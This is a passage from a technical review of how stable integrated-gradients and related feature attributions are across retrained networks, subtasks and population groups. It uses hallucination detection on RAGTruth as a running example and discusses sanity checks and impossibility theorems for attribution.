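Black and colleagues trained two sets of networks, each with 500 networks for each of five tabular datasets and 200 for each of two image datasets. Networks in the first set differed in the random seed for their initial weights, and those in the second differed by one example left out of the training data. For each tabular dataset, they then drew 24 networks and compared the saliency maps of all 276 pairs on the same test examples. For reference, they compared the maps of 24 random examples within a single network.

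The table shows the top-5 overlap for the tabular datasets, with the reference level in brackets.

| Dataset | Different seeds | One training example removed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.20) |
| Seizure | 0.12 (0.14) | 0.25 (0.09) |
| Warfarin | 0.67 (0.37) | 0.92 (0.36) |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 (0.55) | 0.91 (0.56) |
| Adult | 0.83 (0.46) | 0.89 (0.46) |

On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features for the same applicant, barely more than one network's attributions for two random applicants had in common. The dataset is small, with 1,000 applicants, and the predicted labels also varied between networks. For 57% of the test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks gave different labels.

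On Seizure, the top-5 overlap was slightly below the reference level. Unstable labels can't explain this, because the networks were about 97.5% accurate and only 6% of test examples received conflicting labels. The 178 features are readings from an EEG trace, and neighbouring readings probably carry much the same information. If two networks relied on the same spike but on readings one step apart, this would count as complete disagreement in the overlap.

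The overlap on Taiwanese Credit is 0.76, but random examples within one network already overlap by 0.55. Some features have steep slopes for almost every applicant, so part of the agreement does not depend on the particular applicant. This shared part is useful for a global ranking, but the increase above 0.55 is more informative for explaining one person's verdict.

These figures come from saliency maps on small networks, and IG attributions might agree better between networks. IG averages slopes along a line, which can smooth out local differences. It also multiplies each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the same for both networks, so attributions can look stable even if the two networks' slopes don't agree at all.

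### MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (*How Good is your Explanation?*, 2020) included IG when they compared attributions across retrained image networks. They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on a different four of the parts, so every image was new to one network and had been seen in training by the other four. For each image, they measured the distance between the attribution from the network that hadn't seen it and the attribution from each of the other four. They defined distance as one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation.

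They then sorted the distances into two groups. The first holds pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly, and the second holds pairs in which exactly one did. They dropped pairs in which both were wrong. The first of their two measures, mean generalisability (MeGe), uses only the first group:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance when both networks are correct)

A high MeGe means that the attribution barely depends on whether the network has seen the image. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, IG had a MeGe of 0.58. This value is hard to convert back into a correlation because the published scores seem to use a different distance or scale from the stated one. With the stated distance, MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but Fel and colleagues report 0.45 for saliency maps on the same networks.

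The second measure, relative consistency (ReCo), assesses whether attributions differ more when the networks contradict each other. For a threshold γ, let A be the share of distances up to γ that come from pairs in which both networks were correct, and let B be the share of distances above γ that come from pairs in which only one was. Then

ReCo = the largest value of A + B − 1 over all thresholds γ

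Suppose 40 distances lie below a threshold, and 36 of them come from pairs in which both networks were correct, so A is 0.9. Another 20 distances lie above it, and 10 of those come from pairs in which only one network was correct, so B is 0.5. This threshold then gives 0.4. A ReCo of 1 means a threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

IG's ReCo on CIFAR-10 was 0.11 for ResNet-18, which means that attributions were hardly further apart when two networks' predictions contradicted each other than when both were right. For 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the distance the input moves, IG's ReCo was 0.60. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate. The bound is a plausible cause of the higher score, because it prevents the sharp local differences that retraining can produce. But the 1-Lipschitz networks also had a simpler design with far fewer layers, so the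 comparison doesn't isolate the bound's effect. The ReCo of Grad-CAM++, which scores regions by a network's internal feature maps, was however lower for the 1-Lipschitz networks (0.24) than for ResNet-18 (0.49).

Fel and colleagues warn that multiplying by the input can inflate IG's MeGe. Their baseline is all zeros, so black pixels get an attribution of zero in every network. If half of an image's pixels are black and two networks' attributions are unrelated on the other half, the rank correlation of the absolute attributions is still about 0.86. An analyst can check for this by leaving out features at their baseline values, or by comparing the average slopes before they are multiplied by the input. ReCo should be less affected, because multiplying by the same input makes attributions more similar in both groups of pairs.

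### Recent results for IG in speech and gene classifiers

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, kept the differences between networks small. They fine-tuned one pretrained speech model, wav2vec2, with nine random seeds to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent of a spoken command. They froze the first layers, which convert the sound wave into a more compact representation. On every task, accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9% and the nine networks gave almost the same labels.

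For each recording and each of the 36 pairs of networks, they measured the overlap of the highest-scoring 20% of inputs. Shuffled scores would overlap by 0.2 on average. IG with silence as the baseline was generally the most consistent of the four methods they tested, but for most tasks its overlap did not exceed 0.5. The overlap was highest for gender recognition, with a median of around 0.7 when they attributed the output to the frozen layers' representation instead of the sound wave, but it still varied widely between pairs of networks.

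Shen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the number of inputs and their redundancy. A second of sound has 16,000 values, each with a tiny effect, and neighbouring values are highly correlated. Adding up the scores within short frames or averaging them within words did not restore the agreement, which suggests that the networks differ in more than which neighbouring values they use. On the intent tasks, which depend on particular words, the overlap stayed below 0.6 for every method at every level of aggregation. Agreement on these tasks was much higher with methods that remove whole words and measure the change in output. Those methods measure a word's total effect, whereas IG scores combined within a word still come from slopes at individual sound values.

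Global attributions can be much more stable. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, an October 2026 study that uses plain IG for comparison, reports gene rankings from a network with one hidden layer of 25 units. The network uses the activity of 6,941 genes to predict whether a blood cell was exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. For each of five training seeds, the researchers averaged absolute attributions over held-out cells and converted each gene's rank into a percentile between 0 and 1. They then computed the standard deviation of each gene's percentile across seeds.

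If retraining produced unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of a gene's rank would typically be 0.278 of the list's length. The study groups the genes by their position in two regulatory networks, and the median standard deviation for plain IG ranged from about 0.05 to 0.13 across these groups. If every gene had a standard deviation of 0.10, the rank correlation between two seeds would be about 0.88, far above chance. But 0.10 of the list is nearly 700 places, so a gene in the middle could move by hundreds of places after retraining. These medians don't show how stable the top ten places are.

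The two studies are compatible. Shen and colleagues compared local attributions of individual recordings, while the gene study compared averages over thousands of cells, and averaging can cancel out many differences between networks. The two studies' networks also differ greatly in size.

### A theorem about correlated features

More data or better training might seem able to remove the instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under one assumption no feature ranking can have all three of these properties:

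- It is faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher global attribution in the classifier under study.
- It is stable if it is the same for every classifier that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

The assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one classifier that gives the first feature the higher attribution and another that gives it to the second. The proof is short. If a ranking is complete, it must put one of the two features, j, above the other, k. If it is also stable, it must keep that order for every classifier. But some classifier gives k the higher attribution, so the ranking is not faithful for that classifier.

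The theorem's conclusion follows directly from its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues argue holds whenever the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Swapping the two features in any classifier then produces an equally good one with the attributions swapped, as with the weights 1.3 and 0.7 above. Each order is then equally likely, so two retrained classifiers disagree on the order half the time, leaving aside exact ties. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always produces the same classifier or has a built-in bias toward certain features.

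Correlated features in real data are rarely interchangeable. Length may predict hallucinations slightly better than the name count, even when the two are highly correlated. The theorem still applies if a single seed reverses their order, but it does not determine how often that happens. In a simulation with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that rankings of correlated pairs flipped in 16% to 19% of cases, well below the 50% they derive for interchangeable features.

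The paper mainly uses the mean absolute SHAP value, mostly for ensembles of decision trees, but its theorem applies to any non-negative global score, including average absolute IG attributions. Its numerical predictions do not carry over to IG, because they depend on how decision trees choose features. For neural networks, the paper gives no general figure for how unequal the attributions of two correlated features become. The proof has also passed a check in the proof language Lean, which confirms the reasoning but not that a particular dataset meets the theorem's assumption.

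### Separating the classifier from the test data

The studies by Padi and colleagues and by Bouke and colleagues changed both the classifier and the explained examples between runs, so their results combine two sources of variation. Caraker and colleagues recommend training 25 classifiers with different seeds and computing SHAP values for all of them on the same test examples, so that any difference comes from the classifiers.

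If the two sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose that across retrained classifiers, the difference between two features' global attributions averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.05 due to retraining. As in the earlier example of sampling error, let the per-example difference have a standard deviation of 0.5. The total standard deviation is then

√(0.05² + 0.5²/n)

where n is the number of test examples. With 150 examples, it is 0.065, and a run with a new classifier and new examples puts the wrong feature first 32% of the time. With 5,000 examples, this falls only to 28%, and with unlimited test data to 27%. A larger test set can remove the sampling error but not the variation from retraining.

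Classifiers evaluated on the same test set share its sampling error. If the 150 test examples make the difference one standard error too low, it averages −0.011 across classifiers instead of 0.03, and about 59% of the classifiers would rank the wrong feature first. Retraining more classifiers would not reveal the error.

Computing attributions for every classifier on each of several test samples avoids both problems. Each additional test sample requires only more gradients, which usually take far less compute than training another classifier. However, if every classifier uses the same training examples and only the seed changes, the comparison still doesn't measure how much the attributions would change with newly collected training data.

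### What averaging over an ensemble repairs and hides

An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task. Averaging the attributions of M classifiers cancels much of the variation from seed to seed. If the classifiers vary independently, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of √M. The agreement between two ensembles rises accordingly. If the attributions of two single classifiers have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, those of two ensembles of size M have an expected correlation of about

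Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r)

Black and colleagues measured a correlation of r = 0.28 between single networks on German Credit. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.85 between ensembles of 15. Black and colleagues did find that agreement rose with ensemble size, and that ensembling doubled agreement, on average, on their main measures.

In the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, averaging the absolute SHAP values of 25 classifiers reduced the flip rate of correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Bootstrapping the SHAP calculation for one classifier left the flip rate unchanged. Bootstrapping SHAP or IG attributions from a single classifier can't show how much they vary between classifiers.

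The number of classifiers needed depends on how close the two features are. For the average to have the right order 95% of the time, Caraker and colleagues derive

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

Δ is the average difference between the two attributions across retrained classifiers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. In the example above, with Δ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05, eight classifiers are enough. For two closely related measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120.

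An averaged attribution does not always explain the deployed classifier. It does if the classifier is an ensemble that outputs the average logit. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so with a shared baseline the ensemble's IG attribution is exactly the average of its members' attributions. Black and colleagues instead deploy an ensemble that votes and abstains when the vote is too close. With 20 networks trained from different seeds, it abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the other datasets. No two such ensembles made conflicting predictions. A vote has no useful gradient, so the averaged saliency maps describe the member networks rather than their vote.

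Caraker and colleagues instead keep one classifier in use and train the others only to explain it. The average then describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If the deployed detector has weights of 1.3 for length and 0.7 for name count, and its retrained versions are equally likely to have these weights or the reverse, the average gives the two features equal weight. But a fault in the length measurement would harm the deployed detector almost twice as much as an equal fault in the name count. Operators who want to know where their detector might fail therefore need its own attributions rather than the average.

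An average can also hide differences between classifiers. In the example with Δ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05, averaging over eight classifiers usually gives the right order, although 27% of individual classifiers give the opposite order. Averaging absolute attributions hides reversed signs. Black and colleagues show networks that give a feature's score opposite signs for the same German Credit applicant. Reporting the spread across classifiers and the share that give each sign, along with the average, would show these differences.

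## Why do attributions differ between subtasks?

Retraining changes attributions because it changes the classifier. Even when the classifier stays the same, attributions can differ between its subtasks, which are the kinds of case it handles. For example, if the hallucination detector checks both news summaries and answers to questions, word overlap may have the highest attribution for summaries but only the third highest for answers.

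The meaning of a difference in attributions depends on how the developers set up the subtasks. If one output covers every subtask, as when the detector gives each text a single hallucination score, only the inputs differ. If one network has a separate output for each subtask, the explained function also differs, although the outputs share most of their layers. If each subtask has its own classifier, the difference also includes the variation that retraining causes.

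### Three subtasks of hallucination detection

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of responses that six language models wrote from supplied sources. Human annotators marked every passage that contradicted the source or had no support in it. In question answering, the source is three retrieved passages. In data-to-text, it is a JSON record of a restaurant or bar, with up to three customer reviews. In summarisation, it is a news article, either from the older CNN/Daily Mail collection or from recent news.

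| Subtask | Responses | Average source length | Average response length | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 243 | 119 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text | 6,198 | 354 | 159 | 68.6% |
| Summarisation (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3,768 | 648 | 124 | 30.9% |
| Summarisation (recent news) | 1,890 | 369 | 89 | 27.6% |

Hallucinations were more than twice as common in data-to-text as in the other subtasks. Niu and colleagues trace many of them to inconsistent handling of the structured record, such as some models reading an empty field as "no". These rates measure hallucinations in the language models' responses, not which features a detector uses, but they do indicate that a detector receives quite different inputs in each subtask.

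### Four causes when one output covers every subtask

The simplest cause is that inputs lie at different distances from the baseline. Suppose a linear detector gives response length a weight of 0.005 and the baseline length is 100. At the average lengths in the table, the attribution of length is +0.095 in question answering, +0.295 in data-to-text and −0.055 for summaries of recent news. The attribution roughly triples from question answering to data-to-text and is negative for the news summaries, even though each extra unit of length adds 0.005 to the detector's output in all three.

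Saturation is another cause if the operators explain the detector's probability, since probability attributions shrink on confident examples. If the detector is more confident on data-to-text responses than on answers to questions, the attribution to uncertainty is smaller in data-to-text, even if uncertainty adds the same amount to the logit in both subtasks. Explaining the logit instead removes this difference, but the logit of a deep network can saturate too.

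Attributions also differ when features interact. Niu and colleagues sorted the responses in each subtask into three equal groups by source length. In summarisation, the average number of hallucinated passages per response rose from 0.29 for the shortest sources to 0.44 for the longest, but it hardly changed in the other two subtasks. A detector trained on these data could therefore learn that source length matters only in summaries.

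Let s be 1 for a summary and 0 for any other response, and let d be the source length minus its baseline value, in some convenient unit. Suppose the detector adds 0.3 × s × d to the logit. If d is 2, this term adds 0.6 for a summary and nothing for an answer to a question. With a baseline of s = 0 and d = 0, IG splits the 0.6 equally between s and d, so source length receives 0.3 in the summary and 0 in the answer. The attributions differ because the effect of source length differs, but they understate the difference because IG attributes half of the effect to s. If the baseline is a summary, with s = 1, source length receives the full 0.6 in the summary.

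Finally, the detector may use a feature in opposite directions in different subtasks. Suppose it has learned that numbers are often invented in summaries but usually copied correctly from the record in data-to-text responses. Each number might then add 0.4 to the logit in summaries and subtract 0.4 in data-to-text. If the baseline has no numbers, the attribution for a single number is +0.4 in a summary and −0.4 in a data-to-text response.

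Only interaction and reversed direction mean that a feature's effect on the logit depends on context. To tell them apart from differences in distance, an analyst can divide each attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the average slope between baseline and input. The slope for response length is 0.005 in every subtask, even where the attribution changes sign, while the slope for the number count changes from +0.4 to −0.4. The division is unreliable for examples where xᵢ is very close to x′ᵢ, so the analyst should leave those out.

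### Differences between population groups

Population groups raise the same issue as subtasks, because one output covers different kinds of input. In an early study, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Fairness via Explanation Quality*, 2022) trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on data about credit applicants, students and criminal defendants. They divided the people by sex or race and checked whether six explanation methods, including IG, worked equally well for both groups. They repeated each comparison on five random train/test splits.

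IG's explanations differed significantly between groups in 9 of 27 comparisons, more than any other method's. But these comparisons covered several properties of an explanation, and few of the differences were in stability. Dai and colleagues measured stability by adding slight noise to an input and summing the absolute changes in its attributions. IG's stability differed significantly between groups in only one of six comparisons, for the neural network trained on data about criminal defendants. Across all six methods, stability differed significantly in 5 of 36 comparisons.

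A linear classifier cannot produce such a difference if the analyst explains the logit, because noise of size z in feature i changes that feature's attribution by wᵢz in both groups. In a neural network, the slopes may change more abruptly around the members of one group than around those of the other.

Five of IG's nine significant differences were in the number of features with an attribution above 0.01, including one for each of the three logistic regressions. Plain gradients, which use no baseline, showed no significant difference on these classifiers. This is the pattern to expect if one group's feature values lie further from the baseline than the other's. Explanations for one group can then list more features even though the classifier has the same weights for everyone. Dai and colleagues do not consider such a difference a problem in itself, since it may correctly describe the classifier.

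### A separate baseline for each subtask

Using each subtask's average input as its baseline removes the differences that come only from distance. In the linear example, the average signed attribution of length becomes zero in every subtask. But these baselines also remove any contribution from features that identify the subtask, and those features may be the most important thing the detector has learned.

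*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs of this problem in RAGTruth. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated response above a random faithful one, so chance is 0.5. ReDeEP, a detector that uses a language model's internal signals, had an AUC of 0.73 on all responses by the model Llama-2-7B together, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summarisation and 0.40 on data-to-text.

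The pooled figure can exceed all three because it also compares responses from different subtasks. For this language model, 86% of data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, against 52% in question answering and 46% in summarisation. A detector that just scores data-to-text responses higher therefore gets many of these comparisons right. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. A logistic regression on the language model's activations identified data-to-text responses perfectly, so the subtask is also easy to recognise.

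Suppose a detector has only one feature, which marks whether a response comes from data-to-text or question answering. To match the hallucination rates in the earlier table, its logit must be 0.78 for data-to-text and −0.89 for question answering. With a question-answering baseline, the feature gets an attribution of 1.67 on every data-to-text response. With a separate baseline for each subtask, the detector's only feature gets an attribution of zero on every response.

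Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. Attributions from the common baseline explain why a data-to-text response scores higher than an answer to a question, while those from separate baselines explain why it scores higher than other data-to-text responses. Operators who suspect that their detector relies on recognising the subtask need the common baseline. Separate baselines are more useful for finding which features distinguish hallucinated from faithful responses within a subtask.

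Separate baselines can also hide a reversed direction if the analyst looks only at signed averages. In the number-count example, responses with more numbers than usual get positive attributions in summaries and negative ones in data-to-text. Responses with fewer numbers than usual get the opposite signs, so the average is zero in both subtasks, although the reversal is still visible in the slopes.

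Detectors in the same study also transferred poorly between subtasks. Logistic regressions trained on one subtask and tested on another had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Differences in the signs of hallucination between subtasks could explain this, but the same regressions reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the subtask they were trained for, so there was little accuracy to transfer. The other methods were also mostly close to chance, apart from a few results such as an AUC of 0.65 for a detector called SAPLMA, trained on summaries and tested on data-to-text. Because these results measure accuracy rather than attributions, they don't show which features were responsible for the poor transfer, or whether any feature reversed its direction.

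### When the mix of subtasks changes

Pooling attributions over subtasks makes the result depend on how many examples each subtask contributes. Suppose the number count averages +0.4 in summaries and −0.4 in data-to-text. If the validation data contain equal shares of both, its pooled signed average is 0. If the test data are 80% summaries and 20% data-to-text, the average is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = +0.24

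Nothing has changed within either subtask, but an analyst who sees only the pooled averages would find that the feature has no net effect on validation data and a clear positive effect on test data. With enough examples, a bootstrap would correctly show that this difference is too large to be due to chance, which could lead the analyst to conclude mistakenly that the explanation is unstable.

Averaging absolute attributions avoids the problem if only the signs differ between subtasks, but not if the sizes differ too. If a feature's absolute attribution averages 0.6 in summaries and 0.1 in data-to-text, the same change in the mix would raise its overall average from 0.35 to 0.5.

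An analyst can separate the two sources of change. Let pₛ and qₛ be the shares of subtask s in the validation and test data, and let aₛ and bₛ be the feature's average attributions in that subtask on the two splits. Then

Test average − validation average = Σₛ (qₛ − pₛ)aₛ + Σₛ qₛ(bₛ − aₛ)

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix and the second is the effect of changes within subtasks. In the example, the first sum is 0.3 × 0.4 + (−0.3) × (−0.4) = 0.24 and the second is zero. Suppose instead that the average in summaries also falls from 0.4 to 0.3 on the test data. The pooled average then rises by 0.16, with +0.24 from the mix and −0.08 from summaries. From the pooled average alone, the feature would seem to have become more important, although its attribution fell in summaries, the only subtask where it changed.

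Giving every split the same share of each subtask prevents the problem. If the splits already exist, the analyst can average the attributions within each subtask and combine these averages using the same weights for every split. The subtask averages are worth reporting in either case, along with their standard errors, which are larger for small subtasks.

### Several outputs of one network

When one network has an output for each subtask, the outputs usually share all layers but the last. Suppose the output for subtask A is a weighted sum of the units in the last shared layer, with weight aⱼ for unit hⱼ. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the attribution of feature i is

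IGᵢ(A) = Σⱼ aⱼ × IGᵢ(hⱼ)

The output for subtask B uses the same units as the output for subtask A but weights them differently, so the two sets of attributions combine the same unit attributions in different proportions. Suppose word overlap contributes 0.6 to one unit and the number count contributes 0.5. If subtask B depends only on the number count and no other unit responds to numbers, the output for subtask B also has to include the contribution of word overlap, unless the network happens to contain another unit that can cancel it.

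Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, show this effect with IG and a black baseline. They placed images of two digits side by side and trained a convolutional network to name the left digit. They then froze every layer except the output layer, which they retrained to name the right digit. The design let them control how closely the two digits were related.

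When the digits were unrelated, the right half of the image received almost no attribution for the original output. For the retrained output, the right half received some attribution, but the left half kept much of its attribution even though the left digit contained no information about the right one. Mohamud and Brink also averaged the attributions over each half for 1,000 images per dataset and found that, for the retrained output, the averages for the two halves covered largely the same range. They suggest that retraining only the output layer gave the network too little room to adapt. Similar attributions for two subtasks may therefore come from the shared layers, even if the subtasks require different features.

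When the two digits were perfectly correlated, the original network also relied on the right half, which was then useful for naming the left digit. The network's attributions would probably differ in a subtask without this correlation.

Random starting weights can also leave some attribution on irrelevant features. In a fully connected network trained to name the left digit, the right half of the input received attribution even when the digits were unrelated. When Mohamud and Brink retrained the network with the starting weights for the right half set to zero, most of this attribution disappeared, and accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits rose from 97.8% to 98.1%.

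Class probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and so do each feature's attributions over all the classes. With two classes, the attributions for "hallucinated" are therefore exactly the negatives of those for "faithful". Ranking features by absolute value always gives the same order for both outputs, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is stable.

### Separate classifiers for related tasks

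With separate classifiers, an analyst can at least keep the inputs the same by explaining the same examples with each one. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) did this for two language tasks in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*. One model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and the other predicted whether two sentences mean the same. They scored words with a learned mask instead of IG. The mask removes as many words as possible while preserving the model's prediction.

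Javorský and colleagues then compared each word's score with that of the word it depends on grammatically, and ranked the types of grammatical relation by the average difference. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Punctuation was a clear exception, because in the inference model its scores were on average 0.53 lower than those of the words it depended on, but in the paraphrase model they were 0.24 higher. The researchers suspect that a quirk of the paraphrase data explains this. Some items contain two sentences and count as a paraphrase only if the other text also has two, so punctuation helps to predict the label.

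Another experiment tested whether words that matter little for one task also matter little for the other. Removing the 30% of words that the inference model scored lowest from both sentences reduced the paraphrase model's accuracy from 85.1% to 82.6%. Removing the same number of words at random reduced it to about 70%. This is good evidence that the same words are unimportant to both models, but weaker evidence about the order of the most important words, since none of those were removed.

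Agreement was also high between two writing traits in Hemenway and Wolfe's (2026) *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained separate language models to grade the same school essays for expression and for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing assignments and described each essay by 61 features. They then trained random forests to predict the language models' grades from these features and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

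The two traits shared 17, 15 and 18 of their top 20 features on the three assignments. Two sets of 20 features drawn at random from the 61 would share 6.6 on average. The traits differed mainly in how much weight the shared features had. Vocabulary features counted for more in expression, and clause length and sentence control counted for more in conventions. A measure of how well sentences connect ranked first for both traits on every assignment.

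The overlap is based on absolute values, so a feature that raised one grade and lowered the other would still count as shared. Many of the 61 features are combinations of others, so a high rank for one may partly reflect another. The SHAP values explain the random forests, which reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance in the language models' grades. The remaining variance could depend on features that differ more between the traits.

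In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied IG to two versions of a diagnostic task. A language model classified patients from written descriptions of their test results, as healthy or impaired in one version and as healthy, early impaired or late impaired in the other. The study labels the impaired group "Alzheimer's" in the two-class task, but these patients had mild cognitive impairment. The researchers computed IG for the activations of the model's last layer rather than for words.

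Two scores measured how much the attributions changed when the input changed slightly, one relative to the change in the input and the other relative to the change in the output. For integrated gradients (IG), both scores were nearly the same in the two-class and three-class tasks, for every class, and on a second dataset from Latin America, so IG was about equally sensitive to small changes in each case. The scores don't show whether the same features ranked highest in both tasks, because each score compares attributions within a single task.

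The study reports which groups of tests contributed most in each task, but for a separate network that learns to combine IG with five other methods. For healthy people in the two-class task, a questionnaire about everyday activities contributed most. In the three-class task, a word-list memory test came first and the questionnaire fell to eighth of nine. This change cannot be attributed to the number of classes alone, because Mamalakis and colleagues also balanced the classes in the three-class data and the explanations come from a differently trained classifier.

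An analyst could avoid retraining by using the three-class model for both questions. Its probabilities for early and late impairment add up to the probability of any impairment, and each feature's IG attribution for that sum is the sum of its attributions for the two classes. Comparing these summed attributions with those for late impairment alone would show how the feature ranking depends on the question when the patients and classifier stay the same.

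## Does a stable attribution show what the classifier relies on?

A stable attribution does not necessarily show what the hallucination detector relies on. A method that always ranked the detector's features alphabetically would give the same ranking on validation and test data, across subtasks and after retraining, but the ranking would contain no information about the detector. A correct attribution can also be unstable, because attributions should change if retraining changes the detector's weights.

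IG uses the classifier's gradients but multiplies them by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which can make its attributions look more stable than the gradients are. The same can happen with retrained networks. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of an attribution depends on what the classifier has learned, and whether that part matches the classifier's behaviour.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether attributions depend on training. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the attributions with the originals at each stage. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the attributions barely change in either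 test, they can't explain what the network learned.

The tests used Inception-v3 and small networks that classify digits and clothing. Plain gradients changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The rank correlation between IG's signed attributions and the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights.

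Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ can produce this pattern. In the invented example below, the trained and random networks have slopes of similar size but unrelated sign.

| Feature | Distance from baseline | Slope, trained | Attribution, trained | Slope, random | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| B | 4 | −1.2 | −4.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
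| D | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| E | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions is 1 when computed on absolute values and 0 when computed on signed values. Global rankings usually use absolute values, so two splits can agree closely for reasons that have little to do with training.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. If both do, similar attributions are correct for both networks and don't count against the method.

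To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, a network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

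They didn't test IG, so its result on such tasks is unknown. Passing the test is weak evidence in any case, because a method that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and reported its output as attributions would pass easily.

### What IG can't reveal about nearby inputs

The detector's operators may want to know whether a slightly longer answer would get a higher score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that IG attributions cannot answer such questions in general. Their theorem covers every method that, like IG and SHAP, satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the classifier is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

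The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. If a method uses many baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
- The possible classifiers include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units can represent such functions at moderate size.

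Under these assumptions, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the input. To see why, suppose f has a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, and the user wants to know how f behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0).

Suppose a function has one feature, with input x = 1 and baseline x = 0. Between 0.9 and 1.1, f(x) = x, so the output rises with the feature. If a straight line connects this stretch to f(0) = −1, the attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 1 − (−1) = 2. If f(x) = 2 − x on the same stretch, the output falls as the feature increases, but the attribution is still 2. If the rising function had f(0) = 3 instead, its attribution would be −2. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which doesn't determine whether the output rises or falls near the input. Adding features that the function ignores doesn't change these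 results, because those features get zero attribution.

An operator who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell the rising function from the falling one. For any rule the operator uses, the worst-case success rates on rising and falling functions add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. Stability doesn't help, because both functions can give an attribution of 2 every time.

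This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over simple families, including f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. With a baseline of −0.8, the share is about 31%. But with a baseline of 0.8, which their stated conditions also allow, it is only about 2%, because the attribution reflects the local slope more when the baseline is closer to the input. The 25% to 50% range does hold if the baselines average zero.

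Their experiments with trained networks give more reason to doubt IG. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG's predictions were close to random guessing in almost every case. A baseline of the lowest feature values generally did better than one of zeros, but both were often near chance. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though no method did well on images.

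The theorem still allows several methods. In a linear classifier, dividing an attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the weight, which answers the question exactly. The sign of the attribution alone doesn't answer it, since length had a positive weight but a negative attribution in the detector. For very small changes in a smooth classifier, the gradient at the input is enough. For larger changes, the operators can change the feature and run the classifier again.

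Repeated runs take much more computation when many features change together. In an example with ten features and a limit on how steep the classifier can be, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a relevant effect with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs. In their experiments on a single feature, they used 20 altered copies of each example to establish the right answer.

### When only activations and outputs are known

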